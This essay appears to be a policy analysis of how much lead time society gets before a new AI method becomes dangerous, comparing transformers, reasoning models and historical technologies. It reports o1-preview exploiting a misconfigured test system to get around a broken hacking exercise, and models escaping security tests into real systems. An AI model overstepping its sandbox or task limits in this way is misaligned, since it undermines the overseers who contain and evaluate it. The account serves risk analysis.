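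Capsule networks did not repeat that earlier success. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, report that despite extensive follow-up research, nobody had made the design work well on large collections of images. The best version classified 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with about 90% for the best transformers and conventional networks. The researchers tested 121 variants and found that the hierarchy of parts the design was meant to produce never formed. In deeper networks, the training signal used to adjust each capsule faded, and many capsules stopped doing anything.

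Adversarial training, in which one network makes fake images while another tries to spot them, had a similar fate. In 2016 LeCun called it the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. It was the leading method for generating images for several years, then mostly gave way to other methods.

Anyone who wanted to begin safeguards at the first sign of a new paradigm would therefore have had to begin them in 2017 for capsule networks as well as transformers. Better evidence came with BERT's results, 16 months after the transformer paper, and with reports by 2019 that capsule networks did not improve when made deeper. Specialists would have needed to wait one or two years to avoid most false alarms, and that seems a realistic delay in recognizing a new paradigm, even for people who are paying attention.

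How much of that delay is worth accepting depends on how burdensome the response is. If one exciting method in ten goes on to dominate the field, responding to all of them immediately would mean nine wasted responses for each useful one. That is worthwhile if the response is a few researchers spending a month on how the method might fail, but not if it is a new law. Small responses can therefore begin with the first promising paper, while more burdensome ones wait for evidence that the method keeps improving as developers scale it up.

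### What filled the years before ChatGPT

The growth in training compute was certainly enormous, which fits Alexander's claim in Astral Codex Ten that scaling up took most of these years:

| Model | Published | Training compute (operations) | Compared with the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger translation transformer | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 14,000 times |
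| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 900,000 times |

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, so the number above is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the whole scale-up was over before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT at first used an earlier model.

This growth was much faster than the industry's. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute for leading training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would have grown by a factor of about 1,300 between June 2017 and August 2022. The remaining factor of roughly 700 came from transformers catching up with the compute that laboratories could already use in 2017. In October 2017, DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, published the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. Estimates of the compute behind it range from about half of GPT-3's to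 slightly more. Much of that compute went into games the program played against itself, which are easier to spread over many machines than the training of one large network. Still, Google's parent company already had plenty of computers when its researchers invented the transformer.

Laboratories lacked a good reason to use that many computers on a language model. Vaswani and colleagues trained their English–German system on 4.5 million pairs of translated sentences, and the world's supply of such pairs is limited. In 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model and then BERT showed that a transformer could learn a great deal by predicting words in ordinary text, without translations or labels. That made much of the web usable as training data. OpenAI's models then grew from 117 million parameters in 2018 to 1.5 billion in 2019 and 175 billion in GPT-3, and each success made the next expense easier to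 justify. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers also published formulas for how a language model's errors shrink as compute, data and parameters grow, which made a very large training run less risky.

GPT-3 also took a lot of engineering. Its parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than ten times the memory of each chip OpenAI used, so OpenAI had to divide the model among many chips and coordinate their work.

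By May 2020, three of the five and a half years had passed and GPT-3 existed. Opinion about it was divided. Its paper won one of the best paper awards at NeurIPS that year, and the philosopher David Chalmers thought it was one of the most important AI systems ever produced. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued that it had no idea what it was talking about. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that the hype was way too much and that the model still made very silly mistakes. Much of the praise and much of the criticism was true, which shows how little a demonstration settles even when everyone in the field has seen it.

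The remaining two and a half years went largely into making a product. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a user who asked a question might get more questions back. OpenAI used human feedback to train later models to follow instructions, then let anyone use one of them for free through a simple chat window. Google announced a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, in May 2021 but did not release it as a general product. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google before running Microsoft's AI division, has called LaMDA "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro.

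Part of the delay was therefore Google's decision. Several former Google scientists and engineers told a columnist that ideas at the time of the transformer needed approval from several layers of management (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). According to the column, Google had 7,133 people working on AI in 2023, while OpenAI had about 150 AI researchers. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the transformer's inventors, has estimated that Google could have had a model like GPT-3 in 2019 or 2020, and perhaps one like its successor, GPT-3.5.

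That kind of hesitation is unlikely to last as long next time, because a company that has lost a lead by holding back a product has a strong motive not to do it again. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution*, published in Fortune five days after ChatGPT's launch, Carpenter (2022) asked whether Google should be worried. Google reportedly declared a "code red" that month and moved staff to AI.

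So if the scale-up that ChatGPT needed ended with GPT-3, Alexander's "most" is right, but only barely. Researchers spent a good part of those three years discovering that transformers were worth scaling, and more computers would not have sped that up much.

### Would the next method skip the scale-up?

For a training run of GPT-4's size, the arithmetic supports Alexander's expectation that existing machines would make the next scale-up fast. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 modern chips and each delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, around 40% of its theoretical maximum. Then

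2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 5 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about six days. The eight chips that trained the larger transformer in 2017 would have needed more than 8,000 years. The cluster is about 500,000 times faster, and most of the difference is in the number of chips. Each one is only about 40 times faster, but there are 12,500 times as many. Laboratories bought most of the increase rather than waiting for engineers to invent it, and a new method would not have to wait while they bought it again.

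The calculation assumes that the new method runs as efficiently on these chips as the old one. Shah and colleagues doubt this, because companies designed their investments around the current paradigm. For example, *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) recounts how Paul Barham and Michael Isard showed that year that standard software and chips ran even basic capsule network calculations poorly, because they were so specialised for a small set of operations. If a new method could use only 4% of a chip's maximum, the six days would become 58, and at 0.4% they would become 19 months.

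But a method that runs badly on existing chips is also less likely to become the next paradigm. Ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery". The transformer was one such idea, and one of its reviewers remarked on how quickly GPUs could compute it. So most methods that do take over will probably run reasonably well on the chips that laboratories already have. The exceptions would give more warning, since somebody would first have to design and manufacture new hardware.

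The six days also exclude the work needed before the final run. Developers must first find a combination of settings, data and procedures that works at large scale. The same reviewer reimplemented the transformer and found that the schedule for changing the size of the weight adjustments seemed to matter, and that a simple training method that worked for older networks failed. Collecting data may add further delay. A method that learns from text can use what developers have already collected, but one that learns from robots or laboratory experiments might need new data.

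Searching for a recipe takes little extra compute but a lot of time. If a laboratory scales up its training runs from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²⁵ operations in six tenfold steps, all the smaller runs together use only about 11% as much compute as the last one. But people have to prepare each run, work out what went wrong and decide what to change. Assuming two months per step, the sequence takes a year. OpenAI took eight months to go from its first GPT model to GPT-2 and another fifteen to reach GPT-3. Failed runs at full size would matter less than they used to, because each would take about a week rather than a few months.

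Supporters of a new method also have to persuade a laboratory to pursue it. Soon after the transformer paper appeared, its co-author Noam Shazeer proposed that Google abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead. Even Łukasz Kaiser, another co-author, thought the idea was ridiculous. Shah and colleagues expect similar resistance to a new paradigm for as long as the current one keeps improving, because unproven research takes longer to produce results and a change of direction could make expensive equipment and existing skills less useful. But they also note that the rising cost of leading models makes a cheaper method more attractive.

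This resistance probably applies more to rebuilding a company around a new method than to trying it. Six days on 100,000 chips is about 14 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $28 million, which a leading laboratory could spend on a promising experiment without cutting its other work.

If the method suits existing chips and data, the search for a training recipe might take about a year, the final run weeks, and building a product some months more. One to two years from first demonstration to wide use is therefore a more plausible guess than five and a half. That guess could easily be too short if the recipe is hard to find, and nobody has found one for capsule networks.

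The time from first demonstration to wide use could overstate how much warning outsiders would get. Google's researchers published the transformer when they had trained it on only eight chips, so everyone else could follow the scale-up from the beginning. A laboratory that kept a new method secret until it had finished scaling might demonstrate it publicly for the first time on the day it released the product. Governments and outside researchers would then have no warning, although the laboratory's own staff would have had a year or two.

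## Reasoning models from 2024 to 2026: a recent case followed to harm

Outsiders could follow the transformer's scale-up for years before ChatGPT, but they had no such warning of reasoning models. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented the first results of a model called o1 on 12 September, and OpenAI put an early version, o1-preview, into ChatGPT the same day. OpenAI's staff had known for longer. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some of them were excited about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems and was probably a forerunner of o1.

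### Learning from answers instead of text

A language model learning from text assigns probabilities to the possible next words at each point in a passage, and training makes the actual next word slightly more likely. These small corrections all come from things people have written.

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model produces its own material. Developers give it a problem with a known answer and have it write many attempts, each with a long stretch of working called a chain of thought. A program then checks only the final answer, or runs the code to see if it works. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. In the version used by the Chinese company DeepSeek, the score for each attempt depends on how the other attempts at the same problem turned out:

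score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which training on text provides.

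It is also a wasteful way to learn. An attempt may run to hundreds of pages, and the check doesn't show which step went wrong. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, reported Toby Ord's estimate that this training might be only a millionth as efficient in its use of compute as text prediction. A month later it added that the estimate relied on limited data from early models and could be too pessimistic. But this training can let the model discover ways of solving problems that no one has written down.

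Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called o1 "the new paradigm in these models", as quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI debuts the “o1” series, pushing the boundaries of AI reasoning* (2024). There is some basis for her description, since OpenAI's charts showed o1's mathematics scores rising both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Developers could now improve answers by using more computing power after training, as well as during it.

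But o1 was still an LLM, with a new late stage of training. DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3, a language model it had released only weeks earlier. The company later put the cost of renting chips for R1's reasoning training at about $294,000, around 5% of the $5.6 million it reported for V3. Both figures exclude staff and failed experiments, but at that relative cost, reasoning training looks like an extension of the LLM paradigm.

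This case is limited as evidence because reasoning training started with existing base models, chips and customers. A method that replaced LLMs altogether might start with far less and take longer to become dangerous. But anyone who was waiting for a replacement before acting would not have acted when o1 appeared.

### Four months to a free copy

Specialists saw within days that the method worked. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, o1 answered 74% of the questions correctly, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous leading model, according to the newsletter article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* describes how surprisingly difficult it was to invent puzzles that o1 couldn't solve. It had taken one or two years to tell transformers from capsule networks. Specialists were faster this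 time because shared tests already existed and the improvement was huge.

OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from users and described the training only in outline, but rivals soon released their own reasoning models. DeepSeek put a preview of its model online on 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1-preview, and Alibaba released the weights of a smaller one about a week later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that let anyone download, change and sell it, and published a paper on how to train it. R1 scored 79.8% on the olympiad qualifier, about the same as OpenAI's finished o1, which scored 79.2%.

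Calling DeepSeek's work a replication may give OpenAI slightly too much credit. DeepSeek had published the scoring rule above in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, so it was already working in this direction and mostly needed to know that a big effort would succeed. In one experiment, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to V3's base model without first showing the model any human-written reasoning, and its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

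Copying then became even easier. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models and released those too. A rule that applied only to OpenAI, or only to American companies, would have controlled the method for about four months. A week after R1's release, investors reacted to its low cost by selling shares in the chip company Nvidia, which lost nearly $600 billion in value in one day. Much of the public first heard of reasoning models then.

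### The developers' own danger thresholds

OpenAI was already testing its models for dangerous abilities when o1 appeared. It rated each new model low, medium, high or critical for several kinds of risk. OpenAI (2024) said in the *o1 System Card* that it would deploy only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place. It had also trained o1 to reason about OpenAI's safety policies before answering a suspicious request.

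OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose immediately, from low for GPT-4o to medium for o1-preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* explains that OpenAI found the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but judged that it could not enable non-experts to make one. The forum post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* objected that one can't tell from a result about trained experts whether a novice would benefit.

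The cybersecurity rating stayed low, despite an odd result in one hacking exercise. The machine that o1-preview was supposed to attack had failed to start, but the model found a misconfigured control program on the test system and used it to launch a new copy of the target that printed the answer. In January 2025 OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* again gave cybersecurity a low rating, though the autonomy rating rose from low to medium.

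OpenAI warned in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April its revised *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying any model with a "High" capability until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. On 22 May 2025, 252 days after o1-preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. OpenAI activated its safeguards for high capability with ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. At about the same time, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the company's early warning for chemical and biological risk.

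The eight-month interval ends with a precaution by Anthropic, whose *Activating ASL3 protections* states that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed it. The evidence of danger was mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from spring 2025, beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. They also describe a trial in which models without safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone with harmless stand-ins for the steps of acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials had mostly found little or no effect, though they were small and used weaker models. Someone who wanted to make a real weapon would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill. So May 2025 is best read as the earliest reasonable date for danger from biological misuse, and the true date could be much later.

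The protections were ready on time because Anthropic had started early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes measures that make the model harder to use for catastrophic harm and measures that protect its weights from theft. Anthropic began putting them in place while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them. It had set out its system of safety levels in September 2023, a year before o1-preview and 20 months before Opus 4. If Anthropic had waited for o1-preview and then needed the same 20 months, the protections would have arrived in May 2026, a year late. It could surely have worked faster under pressure, but to be ready in the eight months between o1-preview and Opus 4, it would have had to work two and a half times as fast.

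Open-weight models had no comparable protection. R1 came out four months before any company deployed these safeguards, and people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

The next threshold concerned hacking. On 7 April 2026, almost 19 months after o1-preview, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It had no filters it trusted enough for a general release, so it relied on restricting access.

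The extra time was useful. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that the volunteers and companies behind Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. But the judgement about hacking had changed quickly. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI rated the hacking risk of its newest model low, and about fourteen months later another leading company considered its own model too dangerous to sell.

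### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers were using reasoning models well before Mythos. In mid-September 2025, a year after the release of o1-preview, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code programming tool against about thirty organisations. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic disclosed the campaign that November and said it believed the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

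The wider wave came with Artex, a free tool that its developer published in July 2026. It uses a language model to plan and carry out penetration tests, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. According to an FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals and other attackers had used it since at least August. Some went from choosing a target to holding privileged access in less than three hours, and people with very little technical skill could attack several targets at once. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

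The developer withdrew Artex in October, but copies and a commercial version were already circulating. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports 8,427 Artex control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the withdrawal. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so the number doesn't measure attacks, but it shows how little a developer can do to recall a published tool.

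On 24 November, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents and that Artex was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) adds that some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold inside a network.

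The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that an executive order tells US agencies to use the first term in place of the second. The FBI named no victims and gave no total, and the NCSC did not quantify its "marked rise", so nobody outside these agencies can tell how large the wave of attacks was. People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks.

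The intervals from o1-preview are:

| Event | Date | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's preview of a reasoning model | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
| R1 released with open weights | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 |
| First model under stronger biological safeguards | 22 May 2025 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic detects the espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | 12 |
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 18.8 |
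| Attackers using Artex, at the latest | August 2026 | about 23 |
| Start of the NCSC's "marked rise" | September 2026 | about 24 |

The lead time ends at a different row depending on what counts as danger. The data theft and downtime were real harm but fall well short of severe harm to humanity, so by that standard hacking may not have become dangerous yet. A government that took notice when Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025 had about four months before a developer could no longer rule out serious biological misuse, and about 19 months before the rise in attacks.

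Officials had plenty of warning. In 2025 the NCSC assessed it as almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, said AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. Over the summer an open letter with more than 100 signatories warned of a "limited window" to prepare (covered in CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, 2026). By then, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of security tests and into real systems, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

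Yet even the specialists were slow to see the rise. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, wrote on 22 September that nobody had observed a rise in attacks to match the record number of software patches. Officials still had not observed one on 3 November. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the marked rise in attacks to September. The earlier statements may be compatible with this, since attacks could have risen less steeply than patches. But it seems realistic that even an agency whose job is to look for a change in attacks would take around two months to recognise it publicly.

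The NCSC's account also provides the best argument against alarm. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their AI agents used ordinary tools that a typical attacker could already get. The attacks were noisy and therefore easy to detect. Nearly everything the agency saw would have failed against an organisation that followed established good practice. In this case, the technical safeguards were ready years before the paradigm, but many organisations hadn't adopted them. The FBI's advice is partly newer, because it recommends that systems cut off stolen passwords automatically, before a person has had time to look. The response time evidently includes both inventing a defence and getting thousands of organisations to install it.

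### How much of this came from reasoning training

Reasoning training may well have mattered less than this chronology suggests. People in the industry had hoped that a model trained on mathematics and code would become better at everything, as earlier models had when they learned to follow instructions. According to 80,000 Hours, it became clear during 2025 that this wasn't happening. The models were much better at mathematics, logic and coding but couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. At the start, human judges had preferred o1-preview for code and data analysis but GPT-4o for personal writing. One senior employee of an AI company concluded that human-level AI was further off than he had thought, because the fastest route to it hadn't worked. Later models did get better at acting on their own, but 80,000 Hours attributes this to training specifically on such tasks.

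But this is weak reassurance about hacking. A stolen password either works or doesn't, and a program that exploits a flaw either opens the system or fails, so a break-in is much more like a coding problem than like organising an event. The FBI describes agents that rapidly modify failed requests and try any credentials they discover, which is trial and error with a clear result each time. Biological work is harder to check by computer, so the doubts about transfer matter more there.

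Another objection is that reasoning models improved mainly because they got more time to think. 80,000 Hours reports that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from longer thinking, which adds to the cost of every question. That expense did not keep the best performance away from most criminals for long. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question to pass a difficult reasoning test in late 2024, and a year later it could match the result for $11 per question. The gains from longer thinking also depended on training. Older models failed almost every software task that would take a person more than about ten minutes, however long they had to think, and reinforcement learning made the extra time useful.

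Agent tools are harder to rule out as an explanation. In 2023 researchers built a penetration-testing assistant called PentestGPT on GPT-4, which had no reasoning training, and no comparable wave of attacks followed. That suggests better models were necessary. But reasoning models had been on sale for 22 months when Artex came out, and attackers took it up within weeks, so the tool explains the timing of the wave better than the training method does. The NCSC attributes the low cost mostly to these tools, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. The contribution of larger or better base models is unknown because companies keep the relevant training figures secret.

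Reasoning training was therefore probably necessary for the attacks of 2026, but clearly not sufficient. Much of the two years went on things that will already be in place when the next method arrives. Attackers already have agent tools and run them on whatever model they can get, so if a better kind of model accepted the same text commands, they could start using it the day its weights became available.

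How much harm they could then do depends on whether good security practice still works. On 1 December 2026 NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told organisations to reassess their risk, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The attackers of that autumn had relied on security gaps that somebody had left open. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the exercise's designers had not planted any flaw for the models to find, so at least two models can now get into a system without a deliberate weakness.

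## What other technologies show

About two years passed between the first public reasoning model and a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. AI offers few such cases to study, so researchers also look at older technologies, from pyramids to gene editing. Their histories can show how often a technology improves too suddenly to be predicted from earlier trends, and how long people have taken to bring a dangerous one under control.

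### Measuring a jump in years of progress

The broadest search for sudden improvements is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which a small team extended until 2020. The team began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. These came from personal contacts, questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for good examples, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The team then looked for quantities it could measure over a long period, such as the weight of cotton one worker could clean in a day. It completed 21 case studies covering 38 trends.

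They measured a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, the gain of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump of more than 10 years "substantial" and one of more than 100 years "large". They also called a jump "robust" if, in a researcher's judgement, the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

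Nuclear weapons are a good example to work through. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that over about a thousand years explosives went from roughly half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. The earlier progress amounts to two doublings, or one every 500 years, so the bomb was ahead of the trend by about

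log₂(4,500 ÷ 2) × 500 years ≈ 11.1 × 500 years ≈ 5,600 years.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, which uses fuller data, puts the jump at about 7,000 years. But there is no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. Building one more early atomic bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,000 per ton for TNT itself. The price data are thin, but they show how much the result depends on the measure used.

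A jump equal to 7,000 years of past progress measures how far a technology exceeded its previous trend, not how many calendar years of warning people had. The first nuclear bomb test came six years and seven months after the discovery of fission, and some physicists were worried from the start.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, Germany's long-range Paris Gun, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Some of these mattered surprisingly little. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and the Paris Gun was only accurate enough to hit a city. Some famous advances are missing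 from the list. Penicillin caused no substantial jump in the trend of American syphilis deaths, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in the ImageNet competition, though that trend was very short.

Some jumps on the list were foreseeable. Ocean liners held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919, because aeroplanes could not yet fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, and once they had the range, all that progress appeared in the record at once. AI Impacts counts it as a jump of 351 years. Grace makes a similar point about the intercontinental missile, which anyone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted.

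The same thing could happen with an AI skill that is useless until every step works, such as a long attack on a computer network. Testers who recorded only complete successes would see a sudden jump, but they could anticipate it by recording how many steps each model finished.

### How common jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers chose cases that looked abrupt, so that percentage is far too high for technology in general, and they call it a loose upper bound. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of such a jump, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. In its safety plan, Google DeepMind expects gradual progress and draws on this study for support.

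The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. After reading briefly about each, Sempere judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 (24%) seemed to have made big jumps. Sempere guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving 4 in 50 (8%), and rounded this up to a 10% chance that a technology ever makes a large, robust jump.

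This is a fairer sample but a rougher measurement, since it depends on one person's impressions. AI Impacts had already studied seven of the technologies that Sempere considered plausible cases of a big jump, which allows a small check. It had found large, robust jumps in three of them, and applying that proportion to the twelve big jumps gives about 5 in 50, which is also 10%. Sempere raised the estimate to 30% for AI, while saying that this adjustment was not principled. If AI is the kind of technology that jumps, Sempere put the chance at perhaps 2% a year, which makes it 0.6% a year overall.

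These rates apply to a single technology or trend, but many AI abilities matter for safety. If twenty of them each had an independent 0.1% chance of jumping in a given year, the chance that at least one would jump would be about 2%. A trend can also look smooth to the specialists who measure it and sudden to everyone else. Steamships improved gradually for decades, but the American ones that reached Japan in 1853 shocked its government.

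Jumps may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the superconductor of 1987 belonged to a family of materials that raised the temperature record from about 30 kelvin to 125 within two years. Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, a government that sees a jump in AI should expect to have less time than before, and waiting for the field to settle would be a mistake.

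Large jumps therefore seem too rare to be the main reason to doubt a wait-and-see approach. But a technology can also become dangerous faster than regulators can respond even when its progress stays close to trend, and past responses are a better guide to that risk than the frequency of jumps.

### Fission, from the idea to the treaty

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If an atom released more than one neutron whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could keep spreading and might power a bomb. Leading British physicists thought the idea unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard was then considering. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would find it "premature to take some action until it will be too late" (letter quoted in Spencer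 Weart, *Scientists with a secret*, 1976).

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium atoms could split. Szilard then asked Enrico Fermi to keep research on fission secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking every precaution.

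By mid-March 1939, teams in New York and Paris had independently found that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and his friends then came close to arranging a pact. Physicists would send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a rival group in Washington.

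Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They could hardly believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual agreement, and as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of American science were behind it. They feared losing credit and funding to anyone who published first. A mistaken press release had also led them to think that an American group had already announced the same discovery. They published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

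Joliot's team also believed that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. Weart considers them entirely correct about the bomb they had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. But in spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees in Britain, worked out that a much smaller amount of a rare form of uranium would be enough. So the experts had judged the known route well but still had little idea how soon a bomb could arrive.

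Censorship finally succeeded in June 1940, as France was falling to Germany. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which held back the sensitive ones. The American government played no part. Fermi had already agreed, angrily, to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that it would not, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

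This secrecy probably delayed a dangerous rival, but it also kept most of the world from learning of the bomb until the United States dropped one on Hiroshima.

The American government was slow to act on what it knew. In October 1939, President Roosevelt received a warning letter signed by Albert Einstein and set up a committee, according to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*. Weart describes the committee as almost inactive the following spring. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) dates the start of the Manhattan Project, the full American bomb programme, to October 1941. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than four years later.

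Some people had begun work on controls before that test. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt of an arms race in 1944. By March 1946, American officials and scientists had a detailed plan for an international authority that would own the facilities and materials needed for nuclear weapons. Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations that June, with punishments that no country could veto. The plan had failed by early 1947. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts that the Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons first and inspections afterwards, while it continued building its own bomb.

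This failure is evidence that early preparation speeds up a response only if the people who must agree to it are willing to. The plan was ready within a year of the first test, but the two governments distrusted each other and wanted different things. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it had more than enough reasons to fail.

A treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons took another two decades. Ireland made a proposal at the United Nations in 1958, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was signed in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970 (Kimball, 2018, *The NPT at 50*). Five countries had nuclear weapons by then. The treaty now has 191 parties (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, *Treaty on the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (Non-Proliferation Treaty or NPT)*), and nine countries have the weapons. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. The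 treaty came much too late to prevent an arms race, but it probably still helped, because making a bomb remained slow and expensive even for countries that knew it could be done.

### Genes and the ozone layer

Biologists responded much faster to recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from different sources. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that bacteria would copy it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria new resistance genes, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to small loops of DNA that bacteria can carry.

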